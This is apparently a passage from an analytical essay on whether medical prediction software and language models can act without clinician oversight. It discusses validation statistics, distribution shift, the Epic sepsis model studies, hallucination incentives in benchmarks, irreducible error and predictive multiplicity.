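Doctors have no complete model of the patient either. In *From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems*, van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef (2021) argue that a clinician instead builds a "picture of the patient." She combines test results, symptoms, general medical knowledge and what the patient has told her about his life into a coherent account, and she revises it when something does not fit. For the man with pneumonia, the picture might connect his poor kidney function with a painkiller he takes for his back, and might include that he lives alone and forgets his pills. Van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef conclude that software should support the clinician's reasoning, for example by answering her questions about the patient, rather than give her a finished diagnosis.

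This is a plausible description of good practice, and BenBassat gives a similar one. He holds that physicians work with anatomy, physiology and cause and effect throughout a diagnosis, while software that learns only from patient records merely assigns people to statistical classes. That fairly described most medical learning systems when he wrote in 2019. Language models have since been trained on anatomy textbooks as well as case reports, so the contrast is less sharp, but a model that can reproduce a textbook may still reason inconsistently about one patient.

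A coherent account of a patient can still be false. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia may explain away the swollen ankles that point to heart failure, and her account will be just as coherent as before. Coherence therefore can't replace the missing model of the patient. A coherent account is closer to the small models that Collins and colleagues build for single cases, an idea they say they took from research on how people reason with limited time and information. If a local account is good enough for a clinician, someone who argues that software should stay advisory needs a further reason why it could never be good enough for software.

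Critics often call learning systems black boxes because nobody can follow how they get from inputs to outputs. Sendak and colleagues report the reply of a Sepsis Watch team member, who said that the human body is a black box too. Doctors often cannot explain what causes an illness, and they routinely act on information whose origin they do not fully understand. Few of them could say how the laboratory produces a given blood result, but they trust it because someone has checked how often the test is right.

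Doctors have often used treatments before anyone understood how they worked. Surgeons began to use ether as an anesthetic in the 1840s, and researchers still do not fully understand how general anesthetics produce unconsciousness. Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain and inflammation until 1971. Bergman's remote compartment is a smaller example. He and Cobelli put a delay into their equations to fit the data, and the equations were useful before anyone had explained the delay. Later work traced it to fat tissue, where insulin first slows the release of fatty acids. The fall in fatty acids then makes the liver release less glucose.

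In Duke's Sepsis Watch program, a nurse monitors the scores and telephones the emergency physician about each high-risk patient, and only the physician can decide to treat. The team's reasons for this arrangement were the disputed definition of sepsis, the alarm fatigue that an earlier system had caused and respect for the judgment of the staff. The lack of a complete model of the body was instead its reason for not insisting that software explain itself. The team still found that a decision needs a justification even when the score behind it has none. Nurses took to reading a patient's chart before calling so that they could give the physician the whole clinical picture.

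The reply doesn't affect premise 2, but it casts doubt on premise 1, under which software may act alone only with such a model or with a rule whose error is known for this patient. Regulators require less of a drug. They approve it if trials show that it helps a certain kind of patient on average, and doctors then prescribe it without knowing how the individual patient will respond. Defenders of the advisory argument can answer that the doctor sees the patient again and can stop the drug. But that answer supports monitoring, and it would allow software to act wherever a person or a system reliably notices a bad result in time. To justify a broader restriction, defenders have to show that evidence from earlier patients is less trustworthy when a learning system applies it than when a doctor does.

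## What learning systems assume about their data

Doctors and learning systems both rely on what happened to earlier patients. Premise 3 of the advisory argument is that a learned rule's error estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can verify for the patient at hand. Developers have a mathematical guarantee about that error, which is strong if its conditions hold.

### How developers fit and test a rule

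To build a tool that estimates the probability of bacterial pneumonia, developers first choose a form for the rule, such as a weighted sum of age, temperature, heart rate and white blood cell count, which a formula converts into a probability. A program starts with arbitrary weights, compares the resulting probabilities with the labels in the training data, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this until the mismatch stops shrinking. Language models have billions of weights instead of four, but developers fit them in much the same way.

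A rule with many weights can fit chance patterns in the training data. If the three patients with pneumonia in one small dataset all happened to have low sodium, the rule might give sodium a large weight that doesn't help diagnose other patients. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it is why developers measure the error on patients whose records they held back from training.

The measured error is still only an estimate, because a different sample of test patients would have given a slightly different figure. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far off it is likely to be:

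P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test patients, ε is a margin, and the true error is the share of the whole population that the rule would misclassify. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, so ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test patients, ε is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. If the rule misclassified 11% of those patients, then with 95% confidence its true error is between about 9.6% and 12.4%. With 1,000 test patients, the margin grows to 4.3 percentage points.

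Hoeffding's proof requires no medical knowledge, and it holds even if nobody understands how the rule reaches its answers. The guarantee therefore covers an opaque neural network as well as a four-line formula, which weakens the complaint that learning systems are black boxes.

Test results reliably estimate how a tool will perform on future patients only if three conditions hold. Developers must finalize the rule before they look at the test results, since the best of fifty versions may have scored highest by luck. The test patients must be drawn independently, so 93 scores for one patient do not count as 93 patients. Future patients must come from the same population as the test patients. Developers can meet the first two conditions with careful work, but the third depends on where and when a hospital uses the tool.

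### What happens when the population changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or practices a system learned from and those it is used on. The simplest kind is a change in how common the disease is. Suppose a hospital uses a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on 1,000 patients.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
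| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Patients misclassified | 110 (11.0%) | 102 (10.2%) |

The share of alarms that are true falls, as in the earlier pneumonia example, but the overall error also falls, by less than a percentage point. A hospital that checked only the overall error would find it within the 1.4-point margin and conclude that the tool worked as promised, while its nurses learned to ignore the alarms.

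This is also a mild case, because sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. They often change too, for instance when one hospital sees patients on the first day of an illness and another on the fifth.

### Which assumptions a hospital can check

The phrase "same population" covers several assumptions, and a hospital is in a better position to check some than others.

Patient characteristics are the easiest to compare. Before using a tool, a hospital can compare its patients' ages, diagnoses and laboratory values with those in the training data, which takes days and requires no labels. But the same findings can mean different things at two hospitals even if their patients look similar. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a primer for doctors in the Cleveland Clinic's journal, gives the example of a model trained mostly on patients from tertiary hospitals, which take complicated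 cases from elsewhere. If nearly all the patients with calf pain in those records had a blood clot in the lung, the model might suggest a clot for a young athlete with a strained muscle. To detect this problem, a hospital needs to know the final diagnoses of its own patients with calf pain.

Learning systems also assume that medical practice stays stable. A hospital knows when it buys a new laboratory analyzer or changes its antibiotic protocol, although the people who made the change may not think to tell those who run the software. Changes that the software itself causes are harder to detect. If an alarm leads a doctor to treat early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm looks false. If it leads her to order extra tests, she may record a disease that would have gone unnoticed, which makes the alarm look more accurate. A hospital could separate these effects by withholding alarms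 from some patients at random, but few would want to do so with sepsis.

The Cleveland Clinic primer warns that the labels in training data often record what doctors habitually did. If doctors used to prescribe one antibiotic for most pneumonias, a system trained on their prescriptions will recommend it even if another works better. A hospital can ask experienced doctors to check the labels by rereading a sample of charts, but they cannot identify a disease that nobody tested for. Rereading also takes time, and experts can disagree, as described earlier.

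The last assumption, that data are missing for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition, is the hardest to check. Some results are missing by accident, as when a laboratory drops a blood tube. But a lactate test can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors order it mainly when they are worried, so a missing result is a sign that the patient looked well. A rule can learn to use that sign, but it will then fail in a hospital that measures lactate in everyone.

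Research on missing data often simulates only the harmless kind, in which values are lost by chance. Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, used records of 568 patients whom doctors had examined for bladder cancer because of blood in the urine. They deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values and checked whether different methods still ranked the same measurements as most important. Their own method was generally among the most stable. But every value had the same chance of deletion, as when a tube is dropped, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when values are missing because doctors decided whom to test. A hospital can count its missing values and check whether patients without a result fare differently. To learn what the missing results would have been, it would have to test a random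 sample of those patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to a large share of American hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model used the patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100, which it updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

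Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. At the alert cutoff score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the patients it did catch. The model caught only 183 cases, 7% of the 2,552, that doctors had not treated promptly.

The gap came largely from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, and learned nothing from cases they missed. Singh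 added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, since the company and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. A hospital buying an early warning system would still want the researchers' definition.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined how much of the model's accuracy depended on what doctors had already done. They calculated the same measures three times for 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

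| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment began, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some of that drop may reflect how little a record contains early in a hospital stay. But the model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted, a problem researchers call label leakage. A doctor would not count her own antibiotic order as evidence that her patient has sepsis. In this respect, evidence from earlier patients is less trustworthy when a learning system applies it than when a doctor does, because fitting uses any regularity in the records, including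 traces of the decisions the software is supposed to inform.

The sepsis model performed poorly outside Michigan too, though results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, later reviewed 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, and TechTarget reports that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65.

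In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which addressed several known problems and let each hospital refit the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 visits at four health systems that had each refitted it first. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases in each.

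| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version did better than the first version at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were true. The 2021 figures are therefore out of date as a description of the current state of sepsis prediction, although more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

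The sites still differed a great deal. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were true than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in the hospital, which would help explain the weaker results in Michigan and Oregon.

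Missing data was also a problem. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet. As a result, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the definition of sepsis before the model had produced a usable score. The researchers had to leave these cases out, so the published accuracy does not apply to them.

The labels also remained imperfect. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counted as not having it. Alarms might also have prompted those orders and made the model look more accurate. Wong and Currey's team found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. But all four sites had already used alarms from the old model, so the comparison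 cannot reveal an effect that both versions share.

### Schizophrenia models that failed in new trials

For the Epic model, hospitals, definitions and routines all varied at once. Clinical trials offer a cleaner test, because researchers select patients by written criteria and measure outcomes in the same way. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, *Science*, January 2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The data included complete results for 1,513 patients and 217 pieces of information about each, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and treatment. The task was to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks.

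Chekroud and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| How they tested the models | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the patients used to fit the model | 0.72 |
| On held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 |
| On patients from another trial | 0.54 |
| On one trial, after fitting to the other four | 0.54 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is overfitting, which tests on held-back patients are meant to expose. No test within a single trial could have revealed the further fall to 0.54. Of the 20 ways to fit a model to one trial and test it on another, only three gave results above chance.

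Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. Schizophrenia may be too broad a diagnosis, so the trials may have included different kinds of patients. Remission ranged from 24% in the trial of older adults to 47% among people in their first episode. The trials may also have had too few patients or lacked the right information, such as patients' social circumstances. Finally, the outcome may depend on features of a trial that are the same for everyone in it. For example, if every clinic in one trial telephoned its patients weekly, a model fitted to that trial could not estimate the calls' effect, because every patient received them.

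A rival explanation is that the models were at fault. In *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) argue that 217 predictors are too many for 1,513 patients, because useless predictors add noise that obscures weak signals. They used only 33 predictors, mainly the individual items of a symptom scale, with 4,634 patients from 18 trials. Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.64, and it was 0.67 in a separate set of trials. A similar later analysis, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025), found 0.68 on unseen trials, and performance dropped substantially when the researchers added simulated predictors that contained no information.

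The reply argues convincingly that learned rules can carry over to new trials and that the 2024 result does not show that schizophrenia is unpredictable. But with a balanced accuracy of 0.68, the model is wrong about almost one patient in three if its sensitivity and specificity are equal. The 18 trials also tested two closely related drugs, risperidone and paliperidone, so they resembled each other more than ordinary clinics do.

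### Why language models guess

Developers often test language models on medical exam questions. With 1,273 questions, Hoeffding's margin is 3.8 percentage points. That margin applies only to further questions written in the same style by the same kind of examiner, and a nurse's hurried note about the 68-year-old man with pneumonia comes from a different population.

Language models can also write false statements even if every sentence in their training data is correct. Developers first train a model to continue text, which teaches it to produce sentences resembling those in its training data. The model can learn facts that follow a pattern, but other facts are arbitrary, such as the title of a particular person's doctoral dissertation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement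 is true. If nothing in the training data allows a model to distinguish the real title from a plausible invention, it will sometimes write the invention. The researchers asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

Kalai and colleagues trace a model's failure to answer "I don't know" to later training and to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so training a model for high scores teaches it to guess.

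Vempala, one of the paper's authors, proposes one remedy in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and the model's chance of being right is p, then answering is worth p − k·(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k), so the model should answer only when p is above 50% if the penalty is 1 point, or above 90% if it is 9.

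Telling a model about the penalty for errors may not be enough to make it abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and no model ever abstained. With penalties of 5 points or more, every model's average score was below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Some of the same models did abstain on harder graduate-level science questions, so they were apparently able to. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) declined about 21% of those questions when the penalty for an error was 100 points.

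Training works better than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports Kalai and colleagues' diagnosis, since the models guessed differently when the reward changed. It also means that the behavior seen in the 2025 test is not a permanent feature of language models.

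### When the wording of a case changes the answer

With a conventional risk score, a heart rate of 110 is the same input whoever records it. A language model's input includes the phrasing, so a new way of describing the same patient can be a distribution shift. The Cleveland Clinic primer gives the example of a note that a patient "has a cough, but denies fever or shortness of breath." A model may overestimate the chance of pneumonia by giving too much weight to the cough and too little to "denies." A model that has learned to connect infection with fever may also underestimate the chance of infection in a patient who takes high doses of steroids, because steroids suppress fever.

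These examples show how errors could arise but do not measure how often current models make them. The primer also describes two versions of a question about antibiotics for pneumonia, and only the second mentions that many bacteria resist one class of drug. A model might be right to answer the second version differently because it contains new information, but a change of treatment would be worrying if the medical facts were identical.

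*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) altered medical questions more systematically and also varied whether the model had an explicit option to abstain. Adding the option had a greater effect than altering the question, both on how uncertain the model was and on whether it withheld unreliable answers. Doing both had the largest effect. So the format in which a hospital asks for an answer can matter more than changes to the case, and a model tested in one format may behave differently in another.

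The primer advises doctors to ask the same question in two ways and see whether the reasoning stays consistent. This is an easy way to catch unstable answers, but it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that any method that looks for disagreement between answers can miss consistent, systematic errors, and that models also reproduce familiar human misconceptions. If a model has learned an outdated dose from many old textbooks, it may give that dose however the doctor phrases the question.

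### Local validation, recalibration and monitoring

The main ways developers and hospitals can address these failures are to test the software on local patients before using it, adjust its output to local conditions, and keep measuring its performance after release.

To validate software locally, a hospital typically runs it but hides the scores until staff compare them with what happened to patients. This would have shown that the first Epic model ranked patients poorly, and it would show that a cutoff of 37 is wrong for Michigan. Hiding the scores also prevents alarms from influencing the labels. It cannot correct labels that were already wrong, so a hospital that validated the first model against its own billing codes might well have approved it.

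The time needed to measure sensitivity depends on the number of patients with sepsis. By Hoeffding's formula, measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes 738 patients with sepsis. A common but less cautious approximation needs about half as many. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months, so it could finish in a little over two months. A small hospital with ten cases a month would need about six years, or three with the approximation, and by then its patients and practices would probably have changed.

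Recalibration adjusts predicted probabilities to match local frequencies. Suppose a flagged patient had a 47% chance of disease where 10% of patients were sick, and the hospital now uses the tool where only 2% are. Odds are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. The population's odds fall from 10/90 to 2/98, a factor of 0.184. Multiplying the patient's odds of 80/90 by the same factor gives 0.163, which is a probability of 14% and matches the share of true alarms in the second population. The calculation is valid only if the disease produces the same findings in both places. Because this adjustment leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, it could not have raised an AUROC of 0.47. Refitting the whole model to local data, as the four health systems did, can change the ranking.

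Monitoring after release finds different failures at different speeds.

| Failure | What can reveal it | How late |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory feed breaks, or the mix of patients changes | Daily checks of the inputs | Hours to days |
| Fewer alarms are true | Follow-up of flagged patients | Weeks, plus the wait for outcomes |
| The software misses more sick patients | Tests or chart review for a sample of unflagged patients | Months or years in a small hospital |
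| Labels record what clinicians did | Chart review by people who do not see the scores | Only when a hospital orders a review |
| A language model makes the same false statement every time | Comparison with a reliable source | Only when someone checks |

A hospital can quickly detect a large fall in the share of alarms that are true. If 47% used to be true, it would expect 23 or 24 true alarms among the next 50, and finding only 7 would be hard to attribute to chance. At the rate in the earlier example, 50 alarms come from about 440 patients. The wait for outcomes varies more. Doctors usually know within days whether a patient had sepsis, but the schizophrenia trials needed four weeks to measure remission, and predictions of cancer over five years can't be fully checked until the five years have passed.

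Missed cases take longer to find because there is no alarm to follow up. If the hospital identifies sepsis from cultures and antibiotics, as the 2026 study did, a patient whom both the software and the doctors miss counts as a correct prediction in the monitoring data. Longer monitoring by the same method would not uncover the mistake.

These methods address part of premise 3. A large hospital can measure a tool's error among its own patients and notice many changes before they harm large numbers of people. But routine checks cannot cover some labels and missing values, and monitoring can find a new failure only after the software has been wrong about some patients.

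## Why accurate software can be wrong about one patient

Software can be wrong about a 68-year-old man with pneumonia even if the hospital has patients who resemble those in the training data, has correct labels, and has measured the software's error on thousands of local cases. One reason is that his record may lack the fact that distinguishes him from patients whose records look the same. Another is that a different program with an equally good test result might have given a different answer about him.

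### Errors that no rule can remove

Take 100 patients whose records are identical, 30 of whom have a disease. A rule that sees only the records must give all 100 the same answer. If the answer is "healthy," it is right about 70 of them, and if the answer is "sick," it is right about 30. No rule based on those records can reliably classify more than 70 correctly, however large the model or its training set. The remaining 30 mistakes are irreducible error. (The rule with the fewest mistakes also misses every sick patient.)

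In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Carlos Gershenson, who studies complex systems at Binghamton University, used this kind of error to argue against autonomous prescribing. He was responding to a bill, introduced in the US House of Representatives early that year, that would let AI systems prescribe drugs. His main example comes from education. He and his students used data on more than half a million people at Mexico's national university to predict who would finish a degree on time. The best algorithms were right about 80% of the time. Many students had the same grades, age, gender and social background, yet some finished on time and others did not. Some of the causes, such as a pregnancy or a parent losing a job, occurred after the period the data covered.

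*The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025, with Gershenson as a co-author) defines such a limit mathematically. Its simplest example has two classes and one measurement between 0 and 1. A medical equivalent would be a blood marker whose value equals the share of patients who have the disease, so that 20% of those at 0.2 have it and 90% of those at 0.9. The best rule is to classify everyone above 0.5 as sick. It is right for 90% of patients at 0.9 but only about half of those near 0.5, and its average accuracy is 75% if patients are spread evenly over the range. When the researchers trained programs on this problem, a large neural network did worse than a small one, even with plenty of data.

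Finding the limit on accuracy for a real disease is harder. Franco and colleagues estimate it by finding the cases with nearly the same measurements as each case and counting how mixed their classes are. If "nearly the same" is defined too strictly, the estimate drifts toward 100%, because few cases have any others to compare with. Hospital records with dozens of laboratory values almost never match exactly, so researchers can't calculate a disease's irreducible error directly from a database. Rosenthal and Sabuncu (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, write that medical AI lacks tools for measuring these limits. They recommend suspicion of papers that report near-perfect accuracy, since the researchers may have simplified the task or let information about the answer leak into the inputs.

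### Does a person have to decide because errors remain?

Gershenson points out that medical data overlap, like the students' data. A fever can come from the lungs or the gut, and a cold doesn't always cause a cough. He concludes that it is too early for AI to prescribe without oversight, and that built-in mistakes could mean "human supervision will always be necessary" where health is at stake.

The first half of this argument is sound, but the conclusion needs another premise. A doctor who sees only the same 100 identical records is bound by the same limit of 70. If she tries to do better by picking out the 30 patients she thinks are sick, she is guessing. On average she will be right about 9 of the sick and 49 of the healthy, or 58 in all, so her supervision makes the results worse.

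A doctor who examines the patients can learn things that aren't in the record. Suppose she hears a crackling sound in the lungs of 24 of the 30 sick patients and 7 of the 70 healthy ones. If she goes by the sound, she is right about 87 of the 100. But if someone enters the sound in the record, the software can use it too, so the error was irreducible only for rules that used the old record.

Rosenthal and Sabuncu make a similar distinction. They say that bigger models and more data can bring predictions up to a ceiling on accuracy, but that raising the ceiling takes new kinds of information, such as readings from wearable devices, genetic profiles of tumors or facts about how a patient lives. Collecting this information can be expensive. They report that extending weather forecasts by three to five days would require sensors with ten times the resolution. They too conclude that human judgment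 remains essential in high-stakes decisions, though most of the limits they list, including measurement error and randomness, also apply to doctors.

The errors that software still makes justify requiring a person to decide only if that person has information the software lacks or makes fewer errors with the same information. Gershenson claims that people and machines together tend to do better than either alone, which trials of clinicians using AI can test. He also worries that nobody knows who would be liable for a harmful prescription. That is a fair objection to autonomous prescribing today, but a legislature could resolve it by making the manufacturer liable, without changing the number of errors.

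Software can also avoid a forced choice between "sick" and "healthy" by reporting a 30% risk for each of the 100 patients.

### Models that agree on average and disagree about individuals

The next difficulty arises even when the software reports a probability. Doctors in England use a family of formulas called QRISK to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and use the result to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, asked whether other methods would give the same people the same risk. They compared 19 techniques, including neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and QRISK3, the 2017 version of the formula, using the records of 3.66 million patients aged 25 to 84 at 391 general practices. None of the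 patients had heart disease or took statins at the start.

All the techniques scored about 0.87 on the C statistic, the usual measure, which assesses ranking in the same way as the AUROC. But among patients whose risk was about 10% on QRISK3, a random forest gave risks from 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network from 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below that threshold under another model.

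Those ranges all lie below 10%, which suggests that some of the models were wrong. Patients often move away or die of something else before the ten years are up, and many machine-learning programs count them as having stayed healthy. Li and colleagues found that such models substantially underestimated the risk. The C statistic could not reveal this because it measures only how well a model ranks patients, and halving everybody's risk would leave the ranking unchanged. The models were equally good at ranking patients, but not at estimating their risks. Removing the patients who left early changed the size of the predicted risks, but the predictions for individuals varied as much as before.

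In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) built six versions of a QRISK-style formula from the records of about 3.9 million people. They kept the statistical method fixed and changed the information each version used. The table covers women whose risk was 9% to 10% in the first version, just under the English threshold for a statin. The third column covers the middle 95% of these women.

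| Version | What changed | Risks given to the same women | C statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same risk factors as QRISK2 | 9–10% | 0.86 |
| B | Risk factors added in QRISK3, such as migraine | 8.0–13.5% | 0.87 |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, number of prescriptions and others | 7.7–16.1% | 0.87 |
| D | The calendar date | 4.9–15.0% | 0.87 |
| E | The region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 0.87 |
| F | Better estimates for missing test results | 4.4–16.3% | 0.87 |

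With its margin of error, Version A put these women's risk at 9.1% to 9.9%. A doctor who saw that range would think the risk was known to within a percentage point, because the range leaves out any uncertainty about which formula to use.

The calendar date made the largest difference. Rates of heart disease fell by about 4% a year over the period, so a formula that ignores the date gives a patient in 2016 a risk that partly reflects the higher rates of the 1990s. Pate and colleagues estimated that 6.7 million people in England were above the 10% threshold in 2016 under version A, and that 3.8 million of them would drop below it under version F. A hospital can investigate a disagreement this large by checking the predictions against recent patients. Smaller sources of variation are harder to identify. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably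 predict individual risks?* found that individual QRISK3 risks also changed substantially once the formula allowed for differences between general practices.

Models trained on the same data by the same method can disagree about a patient even when given the same information, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) studies this in neural networks trained to classify five kinds of medical image. Each combination of image type and network design had 50 copies, which differed only in the random numbers that set the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, with 1,000 networks, only two were statistically distinguishable from the best copy in their group. Yet the copies did not all agree on 1.2% of blood cell images with one design, and on 50% of breast ultrasound images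 with another. For those patients, the diagnosis depended partly on the random starting weights.

The 50% figure comes from a very small dataset, with 546 images for training and 156 for testing. With so few test images, networks whose accuracy differs by several percentage points count as indistinguishable. A more sensitive image-by-image comparison found many more differences. For one design used on abdominal CT scans, only about 12% of the other copies were still statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Copies also disagreed less when accuracy rose. On retinal scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed went up by about 10 percentage points. Multiplicity does occur, but how much depends on the task and on how much data the developers had.

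Following up patients can settle some disagreements between models. If one model gives each of 2,000 patients a 10% risk, another gives them 5%, and 190 of them fall ill, the second model is wrong about that group and its developers can correct it. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) covers methods for doing this systematically. With 20 patients instead of 2,000, the models would predict two cases and one, and no plausible result would show which was right.

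### One patient belongs to many groups

Behind these disagreements is an older puzzle about probability, which the English logician John Venn described in 1866 and philosophers now call the reference-class problem. A probability taken from past cases is a frequency in some group, and every person belongs to many groups. Suppose a doctor wants to know how likely it is that the man with pneumonia has bacteria that resist the usual antibiotic. Her hospital's records might give the following rates. (The numbers are invented.)

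| Group to which he belongs | Patients | With resistant bacteria | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with pneumonia | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Those aged 65 or over | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Adults with pneumonia and poor kidney function | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Those aged 65 or over with poor kidney function who live at home | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| Those in the previous row who also had a rash after penicillin | 12 | 3 | 25% |

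Every rate in the table is correct for its group. The last group resembles the patient most, but it has only 12 people, so a standard 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 5% to 57%. Adding one more fact, such as his painkiller or home town, might leave a group of one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible, but it leaves open how reliable the statistics must be and which facts to add first.

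A learning system's weights implicitly determine which earlier patients count as similar to a new one, so two programs with different weights compare him with different groups. When Pate and colleagues added the calendar date, they in effect moved each patient from the group "people with these risk factors" to "people with these risk factors in this year."

This is a problem for the advisory argument. Under premise 1, software without a full model of the patient may act alone only if its error is known for this patient. If an error rate is always a frequency in a group, it can be known for one patient only by choosing a group, and that choice is open to dispute. A doctor who says that patients like this one usually do well on levofloxacin has also chosen a group, probably from memory and without counting. A workable version of the premise would require a low error rate in every group that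 there is good reason to consider and enough data to measure.

### The case for the formula

In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if most young offenders from a certain background offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular young man from that background probably will, because he has his own history. On this view, a statistical table can't replace an understanding of the person.

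Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, replied that someone who has to act on a single case is still better off going by the frequencies. In a later essay he imagined two revolvers, one with bullets in five of its six chambers and the other with a bullet in only one. You must hold one to your head and pull the trigger once. This is a unique event, and you will either live or die, but everyone would agree that the choice of gun matters.

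In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or relapse after treatment. The formulas did as well as the clinicians or better in nearly all of them. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found that clinicians did clearly better in only eight. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 statistical review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

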